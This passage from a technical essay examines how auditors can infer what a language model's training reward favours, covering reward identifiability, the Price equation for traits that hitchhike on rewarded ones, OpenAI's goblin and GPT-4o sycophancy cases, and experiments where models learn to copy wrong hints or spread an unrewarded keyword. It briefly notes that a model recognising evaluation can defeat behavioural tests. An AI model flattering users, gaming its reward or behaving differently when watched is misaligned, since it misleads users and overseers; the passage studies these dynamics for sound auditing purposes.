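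In a simple test, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank the original answers perfectly. On paraphrased answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models got only about 2% right because they had learned to favour particular words.

Suppose training makes a language model more likely to begin an answer with "Yes". The probabilities of all possible first words must add up to 1, so "Certainly" may become less likely, although it means the same. An explicit reward model instead scores its internal representation of the whole answer, which is often similar for two answers with the same meaning.

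On realistic data the gap was smaller, and it depended on what had changed between training and testing. These are average accuracies across six language models, where guessing would score 50%:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
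| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did better in one case, when models trained on chat judged maths and code, so they aren't worse at everything new. They are particularly weak at judging familiar content in different words, which is what a rewriting experiment produces.

Razin and colleagues tested another explanation, that implicit reward models struggle because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit models ranked valid routes above invalid ones 99.3% of the time but never managed to write a valid one. So a trained model may have learned to favour something that never appears in its samples. An auditor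 working only from samples, as Beigi and colleagues do, would miss it, but one who could read the model's probabilities might find it.

These experiments used fixed sets of preference pairs. A model trained by reinforcement learning learns from its own varied answers, so its implicit reward may depend less on exact wording. Even so, an auditor who uses the log ratio in place of the scorer should start from answers the trained model writes and edit them as lightly as possible.

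## Whether behaviour can determine a single objective

Sceptics think that the ambiguity Joselowitz and colleagues encountered is unavoidable, and that an auditor who reports a single reward must have chosen it on grounds other than the evidence. Much of their case is mathematical and beyond dispute, but people disagree about how much it matters for an audit.

### Rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

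A reward that is the same for every action fits any behaviour, because it makes all ways of behaving equally good. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), worked out every reward under which an observed policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal, and found that the set is large. They suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies, which is the idea behind the maximum-margin method. This selects one of the rewards that fit but gives no evidence that the others are wrong.

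A constant reward is easy to dismiss, because nobody would build a pipeline around one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found equivalents that are much harder to spot:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here an agent in state s takes action a and ends up in state s′. The discount γ is how much a point on the next step is worth now, and the potential Φ can be any function of the state. Along any route, each potential added on one step is subtracted on the next. Only the starting state's potential is left over, and the agent can't change that, so its best policy stays the same.

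Suppose a coding agent's program is always either broken or working, and the agent earns a point for every step that ends with a working program. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 10 for a broken program and 0 for a working one.

| Step | Original reward | Reward with potential terms |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a broken program broken | 0 | −1 |
| Repairs a broken program | 1 | −9 |
| Leaves a working program alone | 1 | 1 |
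| Breaks a working program | 0 | 9 |

The best policy is to repair the program and then leave it alone, even though the right-hand column looks like a reward for sabotage. Starting from a working program, leaving it alone forever earns 10 points in total. Breaking it and leaving it broken earns 9 points at once, but later losses bring the total to 0. Repeatedly breaking and repairing it earns about 4.7.

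Watching the agent learn may not help either. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given these extra terms makes the same updates as one without them that starts with matching estimates of how good each action is. An observer could therefore mistake the learner's initial estimates for part of its reward.

The problem is often milder for a chatbot. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that many methods treat each prompt as independent and the whole answer as one action. No state follows the answer, so the potential terms reduce to a constant for each prompt, which the Bradley–Terry formula also leaves undetermined. The sabotage table is a warning mainly for auditors of agents that a pipeline scores step by step.

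### Separating a reward from errors in pursuing it

All this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it is rewarded for. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward paired with a planner that turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily remove this ambiguity, even though it can remove others.

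The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any:

- The agent has no reward, and its planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The agent is rewarded for doing exactly what it does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
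- The agent is penalised for doing exactly what it does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each pair needs little more than a program for the behaviour itself. They argue that a sensible account of a person has to include much more, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A search for the simplest pair would therefore tend to miss the sensible one. They conclude that people who agree about what others want must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation.

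The argument that sensible pairs are more complex is informal, and the paper labels it a conjecture. The sensible pair could be complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour it. The same reasoning would undermine physics, since the law "whatever happened was bound to happen" fits every observation. One part of the argument still holds despite these objections. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so a preference for simplicity can hardly distinguish a reward from its opposite.

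In a training pipeline, the planner is the training procedure, which consists of the reference model, the penalty for moving away from it, and the update rule. Developers can read most of this. Many of them write code that minimises the negative of the reward, which is the reversed pair, and they aren't confused because they know which way the optimiser runs. An outsider who has only the trained model has to assume a planner, and will infer the wrong reward if that assumption is wrong. For example, if the model was trained with the original GRPO algorithm, the outsider could blame the grader for long wrong answers that the update rule produced.

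An auditor who wants only to describe what training reinforces doesn't need to separate the reward from the update rule, because the effective objective includes both, but a developer who wants to fix the problem does. Nobody knows the finished model's planner, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies in full to inferring that model's own goals. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a finite set of behavioural tests may not identify a model's objective if the model can recognise when it is being evaluated.

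### What each kind of evidence leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) classifies which changes to the reward would go undetected with each kind of evidence, even with unlimited data.

| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it can't detect |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of a perfect optimiser | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
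| Behaviour of an agent that favours better actions by a known exponential rule | Potential terms; shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average |
| Exact total scores of episodes | Potential terms that are zero at the start |
| Noisy comparisons of episodes | Potential terms that are equal at every start |
| Error-free comparisons of episodes | The same as noisy comparisons, plus rescaling and possibly more |

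Rewards for situations that the agent can never reach are open in every row.

Noisy comparisons reveal more about the underlying scores than error-free ones. If voters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, how often they choose the lower-scoring answer shows how close the two scores are. A reward model always picks the higher-scoring answer, so a log of its winners shows only how the answers rank.

In the running example, a scorer that gave 1.1 points for correctness instead of 2, and still gave 1 for bold text, would rank every pair of outputs the same way as the original, so best-of-n sampling would choose the same outputs under either scorer. Reinforcement learning would produce different models, because it responds to the size of the gaps between scores. A model trained to the optimum with β = 1 would give correct answers 88% of the time under the original scorer and 75% under the other one.

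### What selection logs leave open

Comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, which matters when a pipeline pools scores across prompts. If a recovered reward is one point too high on every maths prompt, it still predicts every comparison correctly. But it wrongly predicts that the filter that kept every output scoring at least 1 would keep all the maths answers, including the wrong, plain ones it discards. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had the same problem when combining several reward models. The lowest of the models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own constant, so they added a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

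The scores of two outputs are also comparable only if a chain of comparisons connects them. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a data set that compares poems only with poems and code only with code. Such a data set doesn't establish whether a good poem should score higher than a good program.

Gaps in the candidate pool are a bigger problem for an audit. Liu and colleagues explain that comparisons can reveal only the parts of a reward that affect the difference between two answers. If every output in the running example were bold, each would get the point for bold text, which would cancel in every comparison. The logs would look the same if bold text earned nothing or lost five points. A mistake about the reward for bold text would show up only when a new model or system prompt led to plain text.

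Attributes that always occur together cause a similar difficulty. If every correct output were long and every wrong one short, we could infer from the logs only that correctness and length were worth 2 points together. Either attribute could account for all 2 points. A single comparison between a short correct answer and a long wrong one would distinguish these two explanations. Logs that contain only easy comparisons have the same weakness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that if the rejected answers are all obviously bad, the data may teach preferences about format or refusals but nothing about subtle truthfulness.

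Sometimes no single score fits the observed preferences. Suppose three voters judge answers A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Then A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. No scoring can reproduce all three results. Dong and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that giving a reward model a richer description of the answers lets it distinguish more of them, but also introduces more comparisons that no single score can rank consistently.

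In such cases the recovered score depends on which comparisons the log contains. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies this sensitivity in reward models generally. If the log has many votes on A against B and on B against C, but none on A against C, a Bradley–Terry fit predicts that A will beat C 80% of the time, but C would win two-thirds of the votes between them. An auditor of human voters should therefore check for cycles before reporting any score.

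### When equivalent rewards are good enough

The main reply to the sceptics is that an auditor rarely needs the one true reward. Skalse and colleagues formally make the point that ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same result in the intended use. *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a post on the Alignment Forum, draws a related distinction between modelling someone to predict their behaviour and modelling them to learn and satisfy what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument concerns the second task. An auditor who asks which outputs a pipeline will select is engaged in the first, so any reward that predicts those outputs is enough.

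This reply is sound as long as the outputs and the selection rule stay the same, but it can fail when they change, as the coding agent shows. When γ is 0.9, repairing the program is the best policy under both of the agent's rewards, and changing how programs break or get repaired would not distinguish them. But if a developer reuses the reward in the right-hand column with a discount below 0.8, the best policy is to break working programs and leave them broken. A pipeline that judged each step only by its immediate score would have the same effect.

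Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models of each size that differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preferences, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. On new comparisons from the same data, the reward models were almost equally accurate, and the standard deviation of their accuracy was less than one percentage point for both summaries and dialogue. But two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Training also changes the outputs, and the reward models' rankings agreed less as reinforcement learning moved the language model away from its starting point. The models were small by current standards, but the larger ones still disagreed.

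So 25 rewards that were nearly interchangeable on the logs would have trained different models. Where the data doesn't determine the score, the base model often does. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model, whichever preference data they were trained on.

A reward model trained on narrow data can also generalise further than the comparisons would suggest. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models to prefer harmful answers, using 1,000 pairs on a narrow subject. The preference for harm carried over to general, open-ended questions, but a harmless preference taught in the same way did not. The training pairs would have fitted an objective that rewards harm only on that subject as well as one that rewards harm in general.

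### Ways to narrow the set

Varying the environment helps if it separates attributes that usually occur together. Suppose a second set of prompts asks for one-word facts, so that correct answers are mostly short and wrong ones mostly long, reversing the original proportions. A regression that omits correctness would give length 1.2 points in the original pool and −1.2 in the new one, while bold text would stay at 1.0 in both. An auditor could then suspect that length is only a proxy for another attribute. But a scorer that rewarded length in one subject and penalised it in another would produce the same pattern, so the auditor would still have to test length directly.

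*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* includes a theorem showing that this strategy of varying the environment can isolate the factors that determine a reward, provided that the environments change only the irrelevant factors and the reward responds to the relevant ones in the same way everywhere. Even then, the factors are recovered only up to a reversible re-encoding. In the running example, correctness and bold text could come back mixed together, and the auditor would still have to separate them.

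A reward inferred from behaviour in one environment may also predict the wrong behaviour in another. For example, an agent's search tool might find a reliable source half the time. One possible reward gives 2 points for a reliable source and none for an unreliable one, and another does the opposite. Searching earns 1 point on average under both, so if answering from memory earns 0.5, the agent searches either way. With a better tool that finds reliable sources 90% of the time, searching would earn 1.8 points on average under the first reward but only 0.2 under the second, so an agent trained on the second would stop searching. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward inferred from behaviour alone may be essentially unconstrained for every action whose outcomes have changed. In this example, an auditor with the scores of individual episodes could tell the two rewards apart,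 because those scores would show which kind of source earned the points.

Knowing the reference model means we don't have to guess what the model was like before training, but the log ratio of two models can't show that any reward was involved. Christian and colleagues point out that for any two models, under mild conditions, some reward would turn one into the other. They calculated this reward for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which come from different companies, using the question about the greatest thing ever. They weighted each word by its average probability in the two models so that words neither model would produce didn't dominate the result. "Freedom" got the highest score and "Love" nearly the lowest, although nobody had trained Llama from Gemma.

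Direct queries narrow the set most, because the auditor can create the comparisons that the logs lack. If every logged candidate used bold text, the auditor can remove it and ask for a new score. A reward model also returns raw scores, which settle the constant for each prompt. People can't give raw scores, but the auditor can ask them absolute questions as well as comparative ones. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a reward model that gives each answer an average value and a spread, which represents disagreement among people. Comparisons alone can't determine both, but two absolute thresholds can. If 84% of people place an answer above a threshold of 0 and 50% place it above a threshold of 1, then, assuming a bell curve, its average is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1.

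The guarantee covers only the kinds of prompts and answers that people have rated, and queries to a reward model have the same limit.

### Evidence that would settle the question

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, the calibration of its probabilities and its effect on later behaviour. For an audit, accuracy on a random sample of comparisons is too easy a test. In the running example, suppose an auditor recovers a reward that gives 2 points for length, none for correctness and 1 for bold text. It gets the main criterion wrong, yet it predicts 81% of the pipeline's choices, counting a tie as half right. It mispredicts every comparison between a short correct answer and a long wrong one, but these make up only 2% of random pairs.

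A better test starts from several rewards that fit the logs about equally well. The Bayesian method of Bou and colleagues produces a distribution of such rewards, and training several reconstructions from different base models would add candidates that a single method might miss. The auditor then finds pairs of outputs on which these rewards differ most and has the scorer judge them. Some pairs should come from the trained model, since its outputs differ from those in the original logs. If the remaining rewards all give points for bold text but differ on length, the auditor can report the finding on bold text and should list length as unresolved.

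When retraining is practical, the developers can also test a prediction about the pipeline itself. In the running example, the correct reward implies that removing the point for bold text and retraining from the reference model will lower the share of bold answers from 73% to 50% and leave the share of long answers at 73%.

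## Whether a trait that spreads in training was rewarded

Retraining a model to test one prediction is expensive, so developers often have to reason from a trend. Selection makes rewarded traits more common, but it also spreads hitchhiker traits, which accompany what the pipeline rewards without being rewarded themselves. If a model's answers become more flattering with every round of training, the obvious explanation is that something in the pipeline rewards flattery, but flattery could also be a hitchhiker.

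In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting them only for tameness. Soubki and colleagues recount that within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. Someone who tracked only the ears might have concluded that Belyaev was selecting for them.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues derive the same equation for a model in training. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, for example 1 if the answer is long and 0 if it is short. The trait's level, T, is the average of s over everything the model writes. A training step changes the probability of each prompt and answer from P to P′, and the reweighting ω is the ratio of the two:

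ω = P′ / P

An answer with ω = 2 has become twice as likely. To get the new level T′, we average the new trait scores s′ under the new probabilities, which is the same as averaging ω·s′ under the old ones. Writing s′ as s + Δs gives:

T′ − T = E[ω·s] − E[s] + E[ω·Δs]

The new probabilities add up to 1, so the average of ω is also 1, and E[ω·s] − E[s] is the covariance of ω and s:

T′ − T = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

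The covariance, called the selection term, is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The remaining part, the transmission term, measures changes in the trait score of the same text. It is zero for any trait of the output itself, because a flattering answer is just as flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for internal traits, such as activity along a direction in the hidden state, because an updated model may process the same text differently.

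The equation has no term for reward, so it accounts exactly for a trait's spread whether or not the trait was rewarded. In the running example, only bold text earns points, but long outputs also become more common. Training to the optimum with β = 1 reweights outputs in proportion to exp(score). The average ω is 1.457 for long outputs and 0.543 for short ones, and 1.462 for bold outputs and 0.538 for plain ones. For a trait that half the outputs have, the covariance is a quarter of the gap between these averages, so it is 0.228 for length and 0.231 for bold text. Long outputs therefore rise from 50% to 72.8%, and bold ones from 50% to 73.1%.

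Comparing outputs of equal correctness separates the two traits:

| Outputs | Long, before | Long, after | Bold, before | Bold, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 72.8% | 50% | 73.1% |
| Correct only | 80% | 80% | 50% | 73.1% |
| Wrong only | 20% | 20% | 50% | 73.1% |

Training made correct answers more common, and those were already long. It didn't make either correct or wrong answers longer. The comparison works because correctness is the only link between length and the score in this pool. An unmeasured link would distort the result, as an omitted variable distorts a regression.

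### What the shape of a trend can show

It might seem that a rewarded trait would at least spread faster than a hitchhiker. In the running example it depends on how hard the developers optimise. A smaller β means stronger selection:

| β | Long outputs | Bold outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63.9% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| 0.25 | 80.0% | 98.2% |

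Under weak selection the hitchhiker is ahead. When β is large, ω is close to 1 + (r − average r)/β, so the change in a trait is about Cov(r, s)/β. The score r is a sum, which means that its covariance with length can be split by source:

Cov(r, long) = 2·Cov(correct, long) + Cov(bold, long) = 2 × 0.15 + 0 = 0.30

For bold text, the same calculation gives 0.25, all from the point for bold text. Length has the larger total because correctness is worth twice as much as bold text and is closely correlated with length. An auditor who knew the parts of the score could tell from this sum whether a trait was rewarded, but a reward model returns only one number.

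Under strong selection, the share of outputs that are long stops rising at 80%, which is the share of correct outputs that are long, while the share with bold text approaches 100%. So a trait that levels off below 100% is slightly more likely to be a hitchhiker. This is weak evidence, because a hitchhiker that accompanied every correct answer would also approach 100%, and a rewarded trait can level off sooner if a penalty limits it.

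A trait can even become less common overall when the scorer rewards it. Suppose the scorer stays the same but bold text appears in 90% of wrong outputs and only 10% of correct ones. Training with β = 1 then lowers the share of bold outputs from 50% to 40%, although the scorer gives a point for bold text. Bold text still becomes more common within each group, rising from 10% to 23% of correct outputs and from 90% to 96% of wrong ones. The overall share falls because training eliminates more than half of the wrong outputs.

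### Experiments with traits that the reward ignores

Soubki and colleagues began with a toy policy small enough to calculate everything exactly. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, all equally likely at the start. Each action had a hidden quality, and higher quality made a reward more likely. They also gave some actions a trait that the reward ignored, and varied how closely the trait correlated with quality. They then trained the policy with GRPO for 2,000 updates.

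The rewards were the same in every version, but the trait spread when it accompanied high quality and declined when it accompanied low quality. If no action had the trait at the start, it couldn't spread.

The changes calculated from the Price equation matched the measured ones. They had to, because the equation is an identity when all the probabilities are known, and it would have matched equally well for a rewarded trait. The useful result is that the direction of the trend followed the trait's correlation with quality, although the reward never changed.

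For language models, the covariance has to be estimated from samples. The team samples answers from the model before an update, scores them for the trait, and runs the same answers through the updated model to get ω. In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answered arithmetic questions with four options, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Except in one set of runs, each prompt included a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested D. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run.

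Counting how often the model agreed with the hint would have mixed up sycophancy with getting the answer right. Instead, the team took 512 new questions and gave each one two different wrong hints. If h is one of the wrong options, the measure is:

P(model picks h when the hint is h) − P(model picks h when the hint is another wrong option)

The measure is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time copied almost every wrong hint. The measure stayed near zero for models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints. The Price estimates ended within 0.033 of the measured changes in every condition.

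Soubki and colleagues present this as hitchhiking, since the reward didn't depend on whether the model agreed with the hint. But copying, unlike length in the running example, was a way for the model to earn the reward. A model that can't do the sums earns 0.25 points per question by guessing, and 0.9 by copying hints that are right 90% of the time. When hints are right 25% of the time, copying scores no better than guessing, and the model didn't learn to copy in that case. Changing the hint while keeping the answer the same would not change the score. A definition of hitchhiking that covers every trait the reward doesn't explicitly target therefore includes both cases, although they have different remedies. Developers could fix the hint problem by making training hints unreliable, without changing the grader.

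In the second experiment, the team trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school maths problems, again rewarding only correct answers. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract 32,768 internal features from the model's twelfth layer, and tracked the five most positively correlated with reward before training, the five most negatively correlated, and five with almost no correlation. They updated only the layers after the twelfth, so that a given text would always produce the same features and the transmission term would be zero.

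Over 20 updates, the first five features generally became more active, the next five became less active, and the controls ended near where they started, although some moved temporarily. The estimated and measured changes at each update had a correlation of 0.98. Most of the change had happened by the third to fifth update, while accuracy on the training problems continued to improve. A feature's initial correlation with reward therefore predicted the direction of its change fairly well, but not the size.

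The team acknowledges that freezing half the network in this way may be impractical in a real training run. Without freezing, a feature's meaning could drift from one checkpoint to the next, and the auditor would have to keep refitting the measure. The estimates also need the updated model, so they can explain a change only after it has happened.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it across several reinforcement learning pipelines. They argue that measurements would give researchers a shared way to test what are now mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread. They are mainly concerned with misaligned traits, because developers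 need to know what causes these traits to fix them at the root.

### The goblins

OpenAI's report on its goblin investigation is a rare public account of a company tracing a trend in its own products. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look alarming at the time, and their cause wasn't clear from the figures.

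The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. That ruled out a general fashion for goblins on the internet, which would have spread more evenly. It didn't yet show that a reward was responsible. The personality's instructions asked the model to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world, and a model might mention goblins in response to those instructions, whatever its training had rewarded.

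OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs to the same task that contained neither. This was closer to the comparison at equal correctness. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out from the others, scoring the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the data sets.

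OpenAI doesn't give the number of data sets. The smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them positive. If the signal had favoured neither kind of output and the data sets were independent, 16 or more would be positive only about 1% of the time, and a larger number of data sets would make chance even less plausible. So the signal favoured outputs with these words. Differences in task difficulty or subject can't explain this, because the outputs being compared were for the same task.

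Other differences between the outputs might explain the higher scores. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful than one without, and the designers wanted this signal to reward playfulness. The signal could have given extra points for creature metaphors themselves, which is how OpenAI describes the result, or it could have rewarded playful answers that happened to contain them. OpenAI's account doesn't mention replacing the goblin with something equally whimsical that isn't a creature and scoring the answer again. The distinction may not matter much for removing goblins, but it would matter to a developer who wanted to keep a playful personality. Penalising creatures would fix a specific bonus for them, but if the signal rewarded playfulness in general, the model would soon start overusing some other playful image.

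OpenAI also had to explain why goblins appeared in ordinary conversations, where this signal had never applied. It tracked mentions over training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. We should expect this if a habit learned under one prompt carries over to others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the change in one answer's probability as a sum over many answers, including answers to other prompts, because an update made for one answer also changes the probabilities of the rest. In the Price equation, ω can therefore be high for an answer that no scorer ever rewarded. The similar increases are good evidence of transfer, although a separate cause acting on both conditions would also produce them.

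Reusing the model's outputs as training data made the tic harder to remove. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards playful answers, some of these contain the tic, and the tic becomes more common in the model's outputs. Some of those outputs are then used for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the next model more likely to produce the tic. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Further searching found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. An auditor who examined only the reward signals at this stage could find none that favoured goblins, even while mentions of goblins were increasing.

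OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. That drop doesn't test the reward explanation, because removing the personality's instructions would reduce mentions even if the reward had never favoured them. GPT-5.5 provides better evidence. It never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so the instructions alone can't have been responsible. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, and OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to keep the creatures out. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. Making both changes was sensible engineering, but if goblins disappear from later models, nobody will be able to say how much each change contributed.

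### When several signals act together

The goblin investigation found one signal to blame, but OpenAI attributes the sycophancy of GPT-4o's April 2025 update to a combination of changes. It says these changes, including a new reward based on users' clicks, weakened the signal that had restrained flattery. Flattery can therefore spread because the signal restraining it has weakened, even if the model was already inclined to flatter.

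Testing the changes individually may miss this. Suppose the main signal takes 3 points from a flattering answer. A new signal based on clicks would add 2, and a separate change would halve the main signal's weight.

| Pipeline | Net effect of flattery on the score |
|---|---|
| Original | −3 |
| With the click signal only | −1 |
| With the main signal halved only | −1.5 |
| With both changes | +0.5 |

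Neither change alone would make flattery raise the total reward. Reversing either one would therefore fix the problem, and the sycophancy has no single cause. OpenAI's explanation also attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes, based on the company's judgment of how its signals interacted. An equivalent of the goblin comparison would score flattering and plain answers to the same prompts with each signal separately, using the weights from before and after the update.

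### When the trend starts in the candidate pool

A trait can also spread when every scorer disfavors it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", about half its answers were helpful and mentioned "AI", while the rest were unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each prompt for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a preference pair.

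When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet only the winner contained the keyword in 41.21% of the preference pairs, compared with 0.12% in which only the loser did, because the keyword came with the better answers. Human judges produced a similar pattern, with 36.05% and 1.31%.

A reward model trained on these pairs learned to favour the keyword, which the labellers had selected only incidentally. On new pairs with similar content, it scored the version with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19.4% to 100%. An auditor who tested only the labellers would miss this unintended criterion, while one who tested only the reward model would wrongly conclude that the labellers had liked the keyword.

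In a separate test, Hahm and colleagues mixed such pairs into ordinary HH-RLHF data. When the pairs made up 5% of the data, best-of-n sampling with the resulting reward model increased the keyword's frequency about as much as when all the data was affected.

The team next replaced their reward model with four independent ones, including SARM, the model with a built-in sparse autoencoder. All four scored answers without the keyword higher when the content was similar. Yet in best-of-n sampling, more of the selected answers contained the keyword as n grew, because those answers were better in other ways.

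SARM provides the cleanest comparison because the team also used it to choose among answers from two models that they had not trained to link the keyword with quality. Although SARM spread the keyword in another candidate pool, choosing the best of 16 answers from these models instead of the best of 4 lowered the share with the keyword, from 15.6% to 13.4% for one model and from 17.6% to 14.8% for the other.

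The running example behaves the same way. If the scorer deducted half a point for length, training with β = 1 would still increase the share of long outputs from 50% to 62%. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when an undesirable trait hitchhikes. Here, keeping the share of long outputs at 50% would take a penalty of about one point, and training would then raise correct answers to only 81%, compared with 88% without the penalty. Removing the point for bold text, by contrast, would not reduce correctness. A developer who mistakes a hitchhiker for a rewarded trait may therefore lower output quality by trying to correct it.

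Hahm and colleagues found this trade-off in real models. With two reward models designed to resist irrelevant cues, the keyword appeared in at most 59% and 67% of answers, but the trained models beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third design, the keyword reached 100% of answers and the win rate exceeded 90%. Repeatedly collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model also slowed the keyword's spread eventually, because both answers in most new pairs contained it and the labels no longer favoured it, but quality then improved more slowly too.

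The researchers created the link between the keyword and answer quality themselves, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces links as strong. But even when answers with the keyword were only slightly better, best-of-16 sampling raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. The share didn't rise when answers with and without the keyword were about equally good.

### What would settle an attribution

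Soubki and colleagues illustrate hitchhiking with the long-tailed widowbird, whose males grow tail feathers about half a metre long. They treat the long tail as a sign of fitness that doesn't itself increase a bird's number of surviving descendants. But the experiment they cite is a good example of how to show that a trait is itself rewarded. In 1982, Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to some males' tails, and those males had more success in mating. The extra feathers couldn't have made them healthier or stronger, so the females must have been responding to the tail, which means that tail length was rewarded if mating counts as the reward.

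Like Andersson's experiment on widowbirds, an edited pair is the most direct test of whether a trait earns points, but it doesn't establish that those points caused the trend. If length in the running example earned 0.1 points, a careful edit would detect this. Yet the share of long outputs would rise to 74.8% with those points and 72.8% without them, so nearly all of the trend would still be due to correctness.

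To measure the contributions, developers have to rerun some of the training with one thing changed. They can remove the suspected reward and keep the prompts, data and starting model the same. Whatever part of the trend disappears was due to that reward. They can also keep the reward and break the link between traits. Soubki and colleagues did this by varying the accuracy of the hints, and Hahm and colleagues did it by making the two kinds of answer equally good. If long answers in the running example were no more likely to be correct than short ones, the share of long answers would stay at 50% after training, while the share with bold text would still reach 73.1%.

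A short rerun branched from a saved checkpoint may be enough to test a trait that responds quickly. The internal features that Soubki and colleagues tracked changed mostly within five updates. Their model was small, though, and a habit that builds up over several generations of models, as the goblin habit did, would need a longer test.

Four runs from the same checkpoint would do much to explain why the goblins spread, covering every combination of with or without the Nerdy reward and with or without creature words in the fine-tuning data. If the words spread only when the reward was present, the reward was necessary. If they also spread without the reward when the data contained them, the fine-tuning loop could sustain them by itself. Rescoring the logged outputs with each goblin replaced by an equally playful image would then show whether the reward favoured creatures specifically or playfulness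 in general.

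## Whether an audit can find criteria nobody thought to test

OpenAI counted mentions of goblins only because one of its researchers happened to notice them. Most audits start from a standard list of features to test, and no such list would have included creature metaphors. Shinoda and colleagues, for instance, chose five stylistic features to study because earlier work or their own experiments had shown models exploiting them.

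With a list of suspected criteria, the auditor can design good questions for each one and compare several scorers on the same scale. Finding that a criterion has no effect is also informative. The list can grow, as it did when Fein and colleagues added answer order and the style of particular models, but someone has to think of each addition. The alternative is to have a language model propose criteria and to test them automatically.

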